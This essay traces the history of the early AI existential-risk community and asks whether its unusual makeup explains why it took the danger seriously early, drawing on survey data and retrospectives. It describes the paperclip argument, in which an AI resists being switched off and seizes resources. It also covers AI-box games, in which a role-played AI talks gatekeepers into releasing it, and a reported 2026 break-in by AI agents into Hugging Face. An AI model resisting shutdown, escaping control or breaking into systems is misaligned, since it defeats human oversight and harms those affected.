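# Was AI existential risk noticed early because the community that noticed it was unusual?

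## Who the early community were, and what it means to notice a danger

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments now treat it as a matter of policy. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration at an AI safety summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Twenty years earlier, governments did not treat it this way, and much of the sustained discussion of it took place on mailing lists and in one or two tiny institutes.

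Those lists and institutes belonged to linked groups, active from about 1990 to 2015, that together make up the early community. The extropians were a largely libertarian movement of the 1990s that was optimistic about technology. They were part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning that also discussed AI a great deal. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to choose where giving and work do the most good. Two research organisations, the Singularity Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, paid some of these people to think about AI risk.

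Members of these circles had a lot in common, and outsiders often found them odd. One explanation for why they took up AI risk early is their background, training, temperament and shared assumptions. On this view, a contrarian, numerate and socially unusual group could take seriously an idea that others found embarrassing. Rival explanations are that other people had already noticed the risk, that everyone would have noticed anyway once AI became capable, that the group's makeup led it to shape a story more than to discover a fact, or that the group got lucky. Which explanation is right is a historical and causal question, separate from whether AI threatens humanity, because a group can be early and wrong, or right by accident.

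### The argument they took up

Suppose engineers build a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal, but the goal they wrote down differs from what they wanted. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the deliberately silly example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. While the machine is weak, the mistake does little harm, because the engineers see it, switch the machine off and try again. A far more capable machine could foresee being switched off, and its goal would give it a reason to stop the engineers, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The same goal would give it a reason to gather energy, raw materials, money and computing power, which it could use to make more paperclips. People are an obstacle to both aims, because they can switch it off and they use resources.

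In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom later defended this idea as part of his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument doesn't assume malice and depends very little on the paperclip example. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, wrote in 2016 that the danger lies in releasing a system smarter than the people who set its goals, because its behaviour is hard to predict and its effects may be impossible to undo.

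The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the machine pursues its goal consistently enough, even in situations its makers never tried, for long-range plans of this kind to make sense. The second is that it surpasses its makers before they can correct it. Omohundro's phrase "sufficiently advanced" doesn't specify how advanced the machine must be. Many in the early community expected an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines improves itself faster and faster, which would leave little time for correction. This is why they argued so much about the speed of progress.

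### From a mailing list to a book

The Extropy Institute, the extropians' organisation, launched an email list in the 1990s for news and discussion. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, by a LessWrong user, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It also reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the cryptographer Hal Finney.

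In September 1998, for example, four or five amateurs and academics argued by email about how abruptly the technological singularity would arrive. This is the point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast that forecasts fail, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea in a 1993 essay. Hanson and the extropian leader Max More disputed Vinge's claims about timing. Vinge referred More to an answer he had already given Bostrom, that computers can run simulations faster than human brains can, and that the resulting speed-up might look vertical to a human. Finney (1998) added that such simulations could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a mind can hold, and cited the chess computer Deep Blue. Finney's point concerns speed and has nothing to do with danger.

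Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute set out to build such an AI, and reducing the risk from it became the mission only after Yudkowsky changed his mind about how dangerous the project was. In June 2001 he published the first full version of "Creating Friendly AI", a long technical essay. Around the same time he ran SL4, a mailing list that was smaller and more single-minded than the extropians' list. Its name refers to the top level of a scale he had devised for how startling people find ideas about future technology.

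Yudkowsky also ran what he called AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting him out. The timeline lists two such games in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the "AI" in all three. The games are weak evidence about machines, since they show what one persuasive man could do with volunteers. But they do show that people were exploring how to control a superhuman system years before any such system was in prospect.

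The community gained a university base in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, starting it with his old posts. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, and Scott Alexander, LessWrong's other best-known writer, moved to his own blog. By 2015 activity on the site had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A new team relaunched it in 2017.

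The rationalists came into contact with effective altruism in the early 2010s, and the ties grew stronger from 2013. Around then the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and sold the "Singularity" brand, a sign that it wanted some distance from its transhumanist origins. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the risk seriously, appeared in 2014, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking brought the subject to a wider public that year. By the end of 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI, the concern was no longer confined to a small group.

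### What the surveys measured

LessWrong began surveying its readers in the year it opened, and *Survey Results*, the write-up of that first survey, covers 166 people. Turnout grew quickly after that. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists 1,090 responses for 2011, 1,195 for 2012, 1,636 for 2013 and 1,503 for 2014. *2012 Survey Results* has unusually full data on temperament. Effective altruists ran their own survey in 2014, and *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) covers 813 people who said the label fitted them, "however loosely". All of these surveys relied on volunteers who responded to posted links.

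| | *Survey Results* (LessWrong, 2009) | *2012 Survey Results* (LessWrong) | Hurford and colleagues (effective altruists, 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,195 | 813 |
| Men | 96% | 89% | 75% of those who answered |
| Median age | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Atheist or agnostic | 93% | 91% | 88% of those who answered |
| Consequentialist (judges acts by their outcomes) | 73% | 62% | 69% |

White people made up 94% of those who gave their race in 2009 and 85% of the 2012 respondents. Political views changed more. Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, at 45% of the 138 people who gave a usable answer. By 2012 they had fallen to 30%, behind liberals at 36% and just ahead of socialists at 28%, while conservatives stayed below 5% in both years. When Rethink Charity surveyed 2,513 effective altruists in 2019, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre left. The early circles seem to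 have become less libertarian as they grew, which fits what people say about the extropians, though 138 answers from one forum are weak evidence about the 1990s.

The 2012 census shows a young, technical readership. About 41% were students. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 37%, a master's for 16% and a doctorate for 6%. Programmers and others in practical computing made up 29%, and mathematics, engineering, academic computer science and physics together accounted for roughly another 29%. Only 39 people, about 3%, worked in AI. Insiders, who work in the field that produces a danger, learn about it differently from outsiders, and LessWrong's readers were overwhelmingly outsiders, though technically literate.

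There is also some numerical evidence that the group was socially odd. The 367 people who reported a score on the Autism Quotient, a questionnaire on autistic traits, averaged 24.1. The test's own control group averages 16.4, and 80% of people with an autism-spectrum diagnosis score 32 or more. About 450 people reported scores on a five-trait personality test, and on average they scored higher than other test-takers on openness to experience but lower on conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The survey's author did not trust that result, since people who take online personality tests are already an unusual crowd. Self-reported IQ averaged 139, while the 378 people who took an online IQ test averaged 126. Fewer than a third of respondents supplied either figure. People with high scores have more reason to report them, so the true averages are probably lower, though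 SAT scores supported the self-reports.

The correlations between their beliefs tell us more about the makeup explanation. Both censuses asked for probabilities on unusual claims. In 2012 the answers on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), radical life extension, the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, aliens and the idea that we live in a simulation tended to go together, and so did answers on global catastrophe. Men gave higher probabilities across this cluster than women did. On life extension, men averaged 24% and women 10.5%. If half the forum had been women who answered the same way, the average probability given to futurist claims would have been noticeably lower. This is some evidence that makeup and belief were connected, but it rests on about 120 women, who had also chosen to join.

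Shared reading may partly explain the community's views. In 2009, people who had read more of Yudkowsky and Hanson gave higher odds to many-worlds and cryonics, which both men had written about at length. Either the posts persuaded people or the unpersuaded left. The survey's author had run a couple of hundred correlations and warned that some would be flukes. In 2012, longer time in the community was still linked to higher odds on many-worlds, but not on cryonics. Most respondents that year doubted cryonics would work. The median estimate was 8%, and 44 people had signed up for it.

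People who think in numbers are also not necessarily good at it. In the 2012 survey, respondents guessed the year of Thomas Bayes's birth and stated how confident they were that they were within 20 years. Those who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time, and long-standing, active members did no better. The 2009 respondents had been fairly well calibrated on the year Edison patented the light bulb. One trivia question a year is weak evidence, but neither result suggests that a habit of careful probability estimates set this group apart.

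Perhaps surprisingly, people who put AI first were a minority even inside the early community. In 2012 the census asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5% and "unfriendly AI" with 13.5%. Two years later, 332 of the 813 effective altruists supported work on AI risk as a cause, while 579 supported work on poverty. Respondents could name as many causes as they liked. The community was unusual because its members could raise the subject of AI risk without having to apologise for it.

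In the 2014 survey, 31% of the effective altruists had first heard of the movement on LessWrong, more than twice the share for friends, the next source. The exact share is doubtful because the organisers had advertised the survey on LessWrong but had not managed to get it onto the sites of several big effective altruist organisations, and 288 of the respondents arrived through the LessWrong link. Hurford and colleagues discuss this at length, and two of the people who gave them feedback disagreed that they had done the best they could to reach the whole movement. As a check, they messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group, but only 28 replied, too few to settle anything. A separate survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours is better evidence that the two groups were linked. It put LessWrong second among the ways people had found effective altruism.

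Later surveys have larger samples and the same weakness. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* drew 2,166 responses, 71% of them from men, and found a median joining age of 24. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* notes that non-response rates are high and probably vary between subgroups. Nobody has a membership list to check a sample against. The person who ran the 2012 census knew people whose lives revolved around the LessWrong community but who had not taken the survey.

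### The years before any survey

Timing is a bigger problem than sampling for the explanation based on the community's makeup. By the first census in 2009, the Singularity Institute was nearly nine years old, Bostrom's paperclip paper was six, and the Future of Humanity Institute was four. The median respondent was 25, and had been about 16 when the Singularity Institute opened. In 2012, only 22% of respondents dated their involvement to the Overcoming Bias days, and as many had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The surveys describe the audience that the early writers attracted, which probably resembled them, since people tend to gather around writers they find congenial, but the surveys cannot show this resemblance.

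The evidence about the people of 1996 to 2008 is mostly archives and recollection. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by the LessWrong writer Luke, draws on extropian archives covering 1998 to 2003. A commenter later found that posts from 1996 and 1997, which Luke had apparently thought were meant to be private, also survived. The site hosting the archive blocked search engines, so for years nobody could find the posts through Google, and the commenter made a public copy. The messages show what people argued and how, but they rarely give the writer's age, degree or job, and nobody surveyed the 2,000 or so people who wrote them.

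Lists of famous members also distort the picture. Wikipedia names eleven of those 2,000 people because of what they did later, so on its own its selection makes the mailing list look full of prodigies. Recollections are skewed in a similar way. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report of an online reunion debate among More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, calls the mailing list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. That may be right, but the report is by an admirer, and the veterans who attend a reunion are the ones who stayed interested.

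### Four senses of noticing

People who argue over who noticed AI risk first often mean different things by "noticed". In the weakest sense, it means stating a danger, which one person can do in a sentence. The mathematician I. J. Good did so in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

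Arguing systematically that a danger exists, rather than just remarking on it, requires premises, a mechanism, and replies to objections. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the clearest case. It appeared almost fifty years after Good's remark, so one historian may credit Good with noticing the danger and another may credit Bostrom, even if they agree about every fact.

Noticing a danger can also mean keeping people working on it. The Singularity Institute, which later changed its name, did this from 2000 with money from the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, through a decade when very few others paid anyone to think about the problem. An organization can do this badly, or on a mistaken theory, and still be the reason that trained people and a body of writing exist when others become interested.

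The most demanding sense of noticing a danger is getting institutions to act on it. The Bletchley Park summit and the British and American AI safety institutes, for example, came about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The early community's part is hardest to isolate here, because by 2023 newspaper readers could see that AI had become powerful.

The answer depends largely on what someone means by "noticing" a danger. Lead time is how many years earlier a danger was taken up than it would have been without a given group. It is zero for stating AI risk, since Good and others did that before the extropians existed, but it could be long for keeping people at work on the problem. A lone writer can state a danger, and a good one can argue for it. A group's makeup had the most room to matter in sustaining the work, because paying people to study a danger for fifteen years takes colleagues, donors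 and readers who do not find the subject ridiculous.

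## The case that the makeup let the community notice

By 2000 anyone could read Good's remark about the last invention or Vinge's essay on the singularity. The early community had no private evidence, and most of its members were outsiders to AI. People who credit its makeup therefore argue that it noticed the risk because of how it handled facts that everyone had. On their account, universities, companies and governments could have pursued the idea but did not because it sounded silly. The community had little to lose by sounding silly, and its habits of thought made the idea look important.

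Alexander (2015), writing as an insider in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, calls it a founding belief of effective altruism that "when math tells you something weird, you at least consider trusting the math". Most of his examples have nothing to do with AI. Someone who wants to cure disease might do more good as a hedge fund manager who gives money away than as a doctor, and someone who wants to reduce suffering might have to think mainly about chickens. He says that people who reason this way look "extremely silly to normal people". The makeup explanation needs this kind of claim, because it describes a general disposition that led to concern about AI among other things.

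### Four ways the makeup could have mattered

The simplest argument is that voicing a belief about a distant danger can damage someone's reputation whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a machine learning researcher in 2013 suspects that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If she says so, her colleagues may think less of her straight away, while any benefit arrives decades later and goes to everyone. She keeps quiet, and so do others who privately wonder about it. A newcomer then finds no experts voicing concern and concludes that the experts have examined the idea and rejected it.

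Something like this happened to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he describes moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the danger, or reluctant to discuss it "for fear of appearing unserious", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. His account is second-hand, but some published opinion from the time fits it. One essay in Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) called worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid".

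Members of the community risked almost no embarrassment by raising the idea, because their friends were already discussing it. Few had a reputation in AI to protect, since most were students or worked in other fields. But embarrassment stops people from saying a great many false things as well as some true ones that sound silly, so a group without it should hold more strange beliefs of both kinds.

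Zack Davis, a rationalist who has been around the community since 2008, denies that its members liked unpopular ideas for their own sake. In August 2025 he wrote to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter working on a book about the movement, that people who want to be correct above all must judge popular and unpopular ideas by the same standard. Holding to that standard would filter out bad ideas, if members managed it.

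Metz had said on a podcast that people can make any claim they want about the future because nobody knows it. Davis replied that a forecaster who gives probabilities is held to a standard, since about seven in ten of her 70% claims should come true. He added that people can give probabilities for things that have never happened, including an AI catastrophe.

After estimating the probability of a catastrophe, a person can multiply it by the number of people who would die. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Someone who only asks whether the catastrophe will happen would answer no at 1% and move on, but someone who does this calculation will want to know whether research could lower the risk, and a little research is cheap. The calculation depends on the 1% estimate, though, and there is no record of past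 AI catastrophes to check it against.

The community's shared view of the mind also matters. If thinking is a computation that the brain carries out, then a different machine could carry it out too, and nothing about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible machine for this. Someone who accepts this moves on from asking whether a machine could ever outthink people to asking how someone would build one, when, and what goals it would have, which are questions an engineer can work on. Someone who thinks that minds depend on something no machine could have won't reach those questions.

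People can accept that minds are computable and still resist the conclusion. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as one quantity that runs from animals through people to superintelligence, because any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. In a 2026 open letter to Pinker, Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" is hard to define in close cases, and that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has beaten the last across very different tasks. When Karnofsky first met the argument in 2007, he agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. He still took about eight years to act on it, so the premise may be necessary but clearly wasn't enough.

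A like-minded group can also help people make a career of an idea they already hold. Research on AI existential risk in 2005 had no customers, no decisive experiments and hardly any outside experts who could tell a researcher that the work was good. Most people drift away from work like that, but colleagues who share the outlook can supply approval, and like-minded readers and donors can supply an audience and money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the former Singularity Institute) and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, which a few donors can sustain.

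In Davis's account of how this support came about, Yudkowsky's early talk of superintelligence struck educated people as religion with computers in it, so he "had to 'back up'" and write a long series of essays on how to reason. Those essays, known as the Sequences, brought together readers who could take the AI argument on its merits. Ray Kurzweil was better known and made bolder promises about the future, but his work didn't catch on as Yudkowsky's did. Davis credits the difference to the philosophy, which people fluent in science and technology found credible. If he is right, the community's makeup was partly a result of concern about AI, because Yudkowsky was already worried and recruited people suited to share the worry.

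Mutual support has a drawback, since people who don't need outsiders' approval can also ignore their corrections. Karnofsky recalls that in the early years MIRI's staff seemed to think there was a real possibility that they would build general AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else, and that they resisted measurable tests of their views.

### Dylan Matthews in 2015 and 2026

The community's makeup has also served as an argument against it. In summer 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists at Google's campus in Mountain View. He expected to hear about malaria nets and factory farming, but most of his conversations were about AI. Matthews's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), published by Vox, described the movement as "very white, very male" and dominated by people from the tech industry. He wrote that its computer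 scientists had convinced one another that doing computer science was the way to save the world. He thought the movement's growing interest in AI reflected its members' class position more than a wish to help actual people.

Matthews also attacked the arithmetic. Attendees had told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because something like 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes his objection that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". His deeper complaint was that the probabilities were invented. If a $1,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 expected lives. If it lowers the chance by 10^-66, it saves less than a trillionth of one life. Matthews didn't believe anyone could tell these two cases apart.

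Alexander replied that we can, because almost nothing is as unlikely as 10^-66. He imagined a researcher who has won the lottery twice in a row and who, moments before switching on a dangerous AI, is carried off by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by a terrorist. He put the chance of all that, plus a tied election, at about 10^-65. He is right that invented numbers still have to be believable. But ruling out 10^-66 leaves an enormous range of possible probabilities, and it doesn't exclude the possibility that a donation makes things worse. Matthews had raised that worry, and *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015) answered that even if one research plan backfired, it would be odd if every way of working on the problem did.

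Alexander also pointed out that the AI risk movement rarely relied on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, a style of argument its members call Pascal's mugging and mostly reject. Karnofsky had thought that most of MIRI's supporters argued this way, but he changed his mind when he got to know key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, who claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for their main scenarios and gave reasons for those estimates.

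Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, responded to the charge of professional self-interest. He said that early adopters of the view were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that many computer scientists adopted it later. He became worried himself while studying genetics and economics. Nobody has a list of early adopters to check this against, but his account fits the small number of AI workers in the LessWrong census.

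Eleven years after the article, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. Some of the people he had met in 2015 had since become influential in AI. Chris Olah had more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris had started the safety organisation Redwood Research. They had taken a big risk with their careers, and Matthews thought it had worked out.

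He also tried to work out which rules of thumb had misled him. Only a small community took the danger seriously, and he had assumed that a real danger would worry more people. He had expected computer scientists to issue joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers to prepare for a shock. He now thinks that mainstream institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in trying. He was also biased against anything that resembled futurism. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist", and considered self-driving cars a respectable topic because companies were already testing them. A machine that could outsmart people seemed frivolous to him. He suspects that much of academia shares this bias.

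Matthews still regards long-range speculation as unreliable, and he mentions the extropians' record as a case where it went badly wrong. He also doubts predictions of 30% annual economic growth. He doesn't think his mistake was failing to adopt the community's exact estimate of the danger, since its members disagreed then and still do, and some of the people he names had not yet moved into AI safety in 2015. But he has become much more willing to listen, partly because two forecasters from these circles predicted AI's progress in 2025 very well. He calls his new trust in the community a blunt heuristic.

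His evidence also supports only part of his change of mind. The progress of AI vindicates people who expected AI to matter a great deal, but it doesn't settle whether AI could destroy humanity, which was the concern that sounded strangest. The people he remembers from 2015 include several who became prominent, and he says he doesn't remember everyone. He also now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI risk. None of this makes him wrong, but one honest sceptic's retraction is better evidence about his old rules of thumb than about what caused the community to worry.

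### Holden Karnofsky and the missing experts

Karnofsky changed his mind ten years before Matthews, and for different reasons. When he met the future effective altruists in 2007, he found them interesting and liked their style of argument, but he held back because nobody with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI. He assumed that any important topic has experts, and that if they were silent, they probably had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them.

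In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI and guessed what the unstated objection was. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. He thought engineers might instead build a tool, which gives people information and leaves them to act on it. A tool has no plan of its own, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. His friends in technical jobs found the distinction intuitive, and MIRI's supporters had no answer that satisfied him.

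This view led Karnofsky to expect that AI researchers would ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because its message seemed very close to what MIRI had been saying for years. Instead the book got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The criticisms he read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. After the Puerto Rico conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden objections did not exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and it now seemed to him that an agent might be easier to build than a tool.

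He decided that no academic field was responsible for the question. It mixed technical and social matters, belonged to no particular branch of computer science and affected nothing in the near term. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He had considered the interest in it "a strange obsession of the community", but now called it "a case of genuine early insight and impact".

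Karnofsky wrote this in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so hindsight about chatbots can't explain it. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence than Matthews's that the experts were silent because they hadn't engaged with the argument, not because they had an unstated rebuttal. It is weaker evidence that the community was right. Karnofsky called the argument "far from a settled case" and said his new views might be as flawed as his old ones. He also admitted that his social circle had played a small part, since he shared a house with a former employee of the Future of Humanity Institute.

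Although he mentions embarrassment, he came to think the silence arose because successful people are often too busy to consider questions like this and have trained their minds for the work that made them successful. If he is right, the community's advantage was mostly time and attention, which a group with quite a different temperament could also have had.

### The correct contrarian cluster

If the community had a general gift for finding unpopular truths, its record on other questions should show it. Yudkowsky (2009) worked out a version of this idea in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, years before outsiders took any interest. He begins with the suspicion that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He supposes that some people generally tend to hold contrarian views, whether true or false, and that a smaller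 group holds contrarian views because its members look into things carefully and can tell which experts to trust. The problem is to find the smaller group inside the larger one.

His method was to ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian claims and use a few that are certainly right as anchors. He proposed atheism, the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, and the rejection of philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without any experience. If people who got the anchors right were unusually likely to believe a claim that was still open, such as that cold fusion is real, he would look into it more deeply. Applying this method to AI would mean checking whether people with a good record on settled controversies also worried about superintelligence.

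Yudkowsky recognized some of the method's problems. His three anchors resemble each other more than they resemble questions about, say, diet, and adding others raises the chance that one is wrong. One commenter on his post objected that people who can't follow the mathematics could hardly be certain of many-worlds when physicists who do follow it still disagree. Another thought he was encouraging readers to signal agreement with him on his chosen questions, which would spoil them as a test. The link between reading Yudkowsky and favouring many-worlds in the 2009 survey lends this some support. Yudkowsky also thought people should rely little on the method and mostly examine the arguments themselves. He noted that he could not claim for AI the most convincing outside sign of a correct contrarian, which is that the establishment has ignored its own experimental data for decades.

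About five years later Scott Alexander asked whether there might be a "general factor of correctness". People who follow expert consensus would score well on most questions, so he suggested counting only the cases where someone departs from it, with points for being right and a penalty for being wrong. He worried that the score might just measure intelligence or education, or might only separate deluded people from everyone else without identifying anyone unusually good.

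Alexander's evidence was thin. He used LessWrong survey data to build a rough measure of how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, and found that it correlated with belief in global warming at 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variation. He was more impressed by the Good Judgment Project, in which a small group out of a few thousand volunteers kept beating the rest at forecasting world events. But that group had done this only for international affairs, and Alexander said he would want to see its members predict sports results or the climate before he believed they had a general skill at prediction.

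### What has to be true

The argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance of holding.

This case requires that the community noticed the danger when institutions did not. GiveWell's short list of organisations in 2015 and Karnofsky's failure to find a field that took responsibility for the problem support this premise, and popular accounts usually repeat it. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026), credits the early theorising to "a subset of Silicon Valley nerds" and one influential philosopher. The premise is plausible if noticing means keeping people at work on the danger, but false if it means only stating it. Karnofsky said that the attention had come "significantly (though not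 exclusively)" from effective altruists.

For this case to hold, the community's makeup must also have caused it to notice the risk. Karnofsky's explanation from time and attention competes with that claim, as does Davis's history, in which Yudkowsky's concern came before most of the community existed. Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute, went further in a conversation with Davis and Metz in October 2025, saying that the danger had been obvious since *Frankenstein* and that every ten-year-old understands it. He said that he and Yudkowsky had found that cab drivers and people in shops responded more sensibly than educated people did. If that is right, the community had no special ability to see the danger, and we need to explain why educated people did not see it. A low concern for reputation could still be part of that explanation.

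A defender of the argument then has to rule out luck. A group that backs twenty unlikely ideas, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of being right, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right, and people will remember that one. So a single success is weak evidence that the group's makeup helped unless we also know its hit rate, the share of its resolved unusual claims that proved right.

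Finally, the case requires that recognition would have come much later without the community. Supporters can point to politicians who learned the argument from its members. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that the US congressman Greg Casar took up the concern directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thinks the book prepared Casar and others to react when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Soares, though, says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That changed after the break-in and a researcher's public resignation, when about six lawmakers came through a meeting he had arranged with one, asking how much time was left. These events brought them to the meeting, though the book may have given them an explanation.

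## The case that others had noticed already

The early community deserves credit for noticing AI existential risk only if other people missed it. In 2012 Luke, the LessWrong writer who collected the extropian archives, compiled a timeline of the ideas behind the worry. It runs from 1863 to 1993, ending before most of the community existed. Luke concluded that the ideas grew over many decades as they passed from mind to mind, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men". He told a reader that the history might reduce "unwarranted hero worship", and that he had found no good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere.

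On this view, the community inherited its argument from earlier writers. How much it inherited depends on which part we look for. The argument makes three claims: that machines could take over, that they could misread the goals we give them, as in the paperclip example, and that they could improve themselves too fast for anyone to correct them. These claims are independent, and most early writers held only one.

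### Three writers outside computing

In June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who was in his twenties. *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early journalism, reprints it in full. Butler treated machines as a kingdom of life that develops much faster than animals because people keep improving the useful ones. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote. He thought the machines would treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed and repair them and to build their successors. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine.

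Butler's letter describes machines taking over and a rough form of self-improvement, since he noted that machines already helped to make machines, but it doesn't discuss misread goals. It is hard to tell how serious he was. He signed the letter with a false name, offered the subject free of charge to the local Philosophical Society, and promised to work on it himself "at some future and indefinite period". In 1865 he wrote another article for the same paper calling it "a mistake" to expect the machines to triumph, because they were extra limbs of the human body. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

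Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) ends with robots killing all of humanity except one man. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to the modern worry. Nobody built its machines to be hostile, but they follow their one rule, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so thoroughly that they interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist. Luke reads the story as an example of what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, where a machine satisfies the words of its goal in a way its makers never wanted.

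### The mathematicians

In 1951 Alan Turing, then a reader in mathematics at Manchester and deputy director of its computing laboratory, gave two talks on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible. He said such machines would soon surpass us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, citing Butler's *Erewhon*. In the other talk he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and put it within the next thousand years. He thought people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still be greatly humbled.

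Historians disagree about how to take these remarks. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads them as satire with a serious purpose. He argues that Turing believed such machines were possible, but was mocking intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable, and hoped that intelligent machines would spread power more evenly. If this is right, Turing predicted a takeover without much regretting it. He did use the word "danger", so it would be wrong to say that he missed the risk, but he said nothing about what the machines would want or how anyone might influence it.

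The idea of machine self-improvement came from John von Neumann and I. J. Good. Von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, said in lectures in 1949 that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while above it the process of machines building machines "can become explosive". He was describing a theory of automata, not warning of a danger. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" could lead to utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

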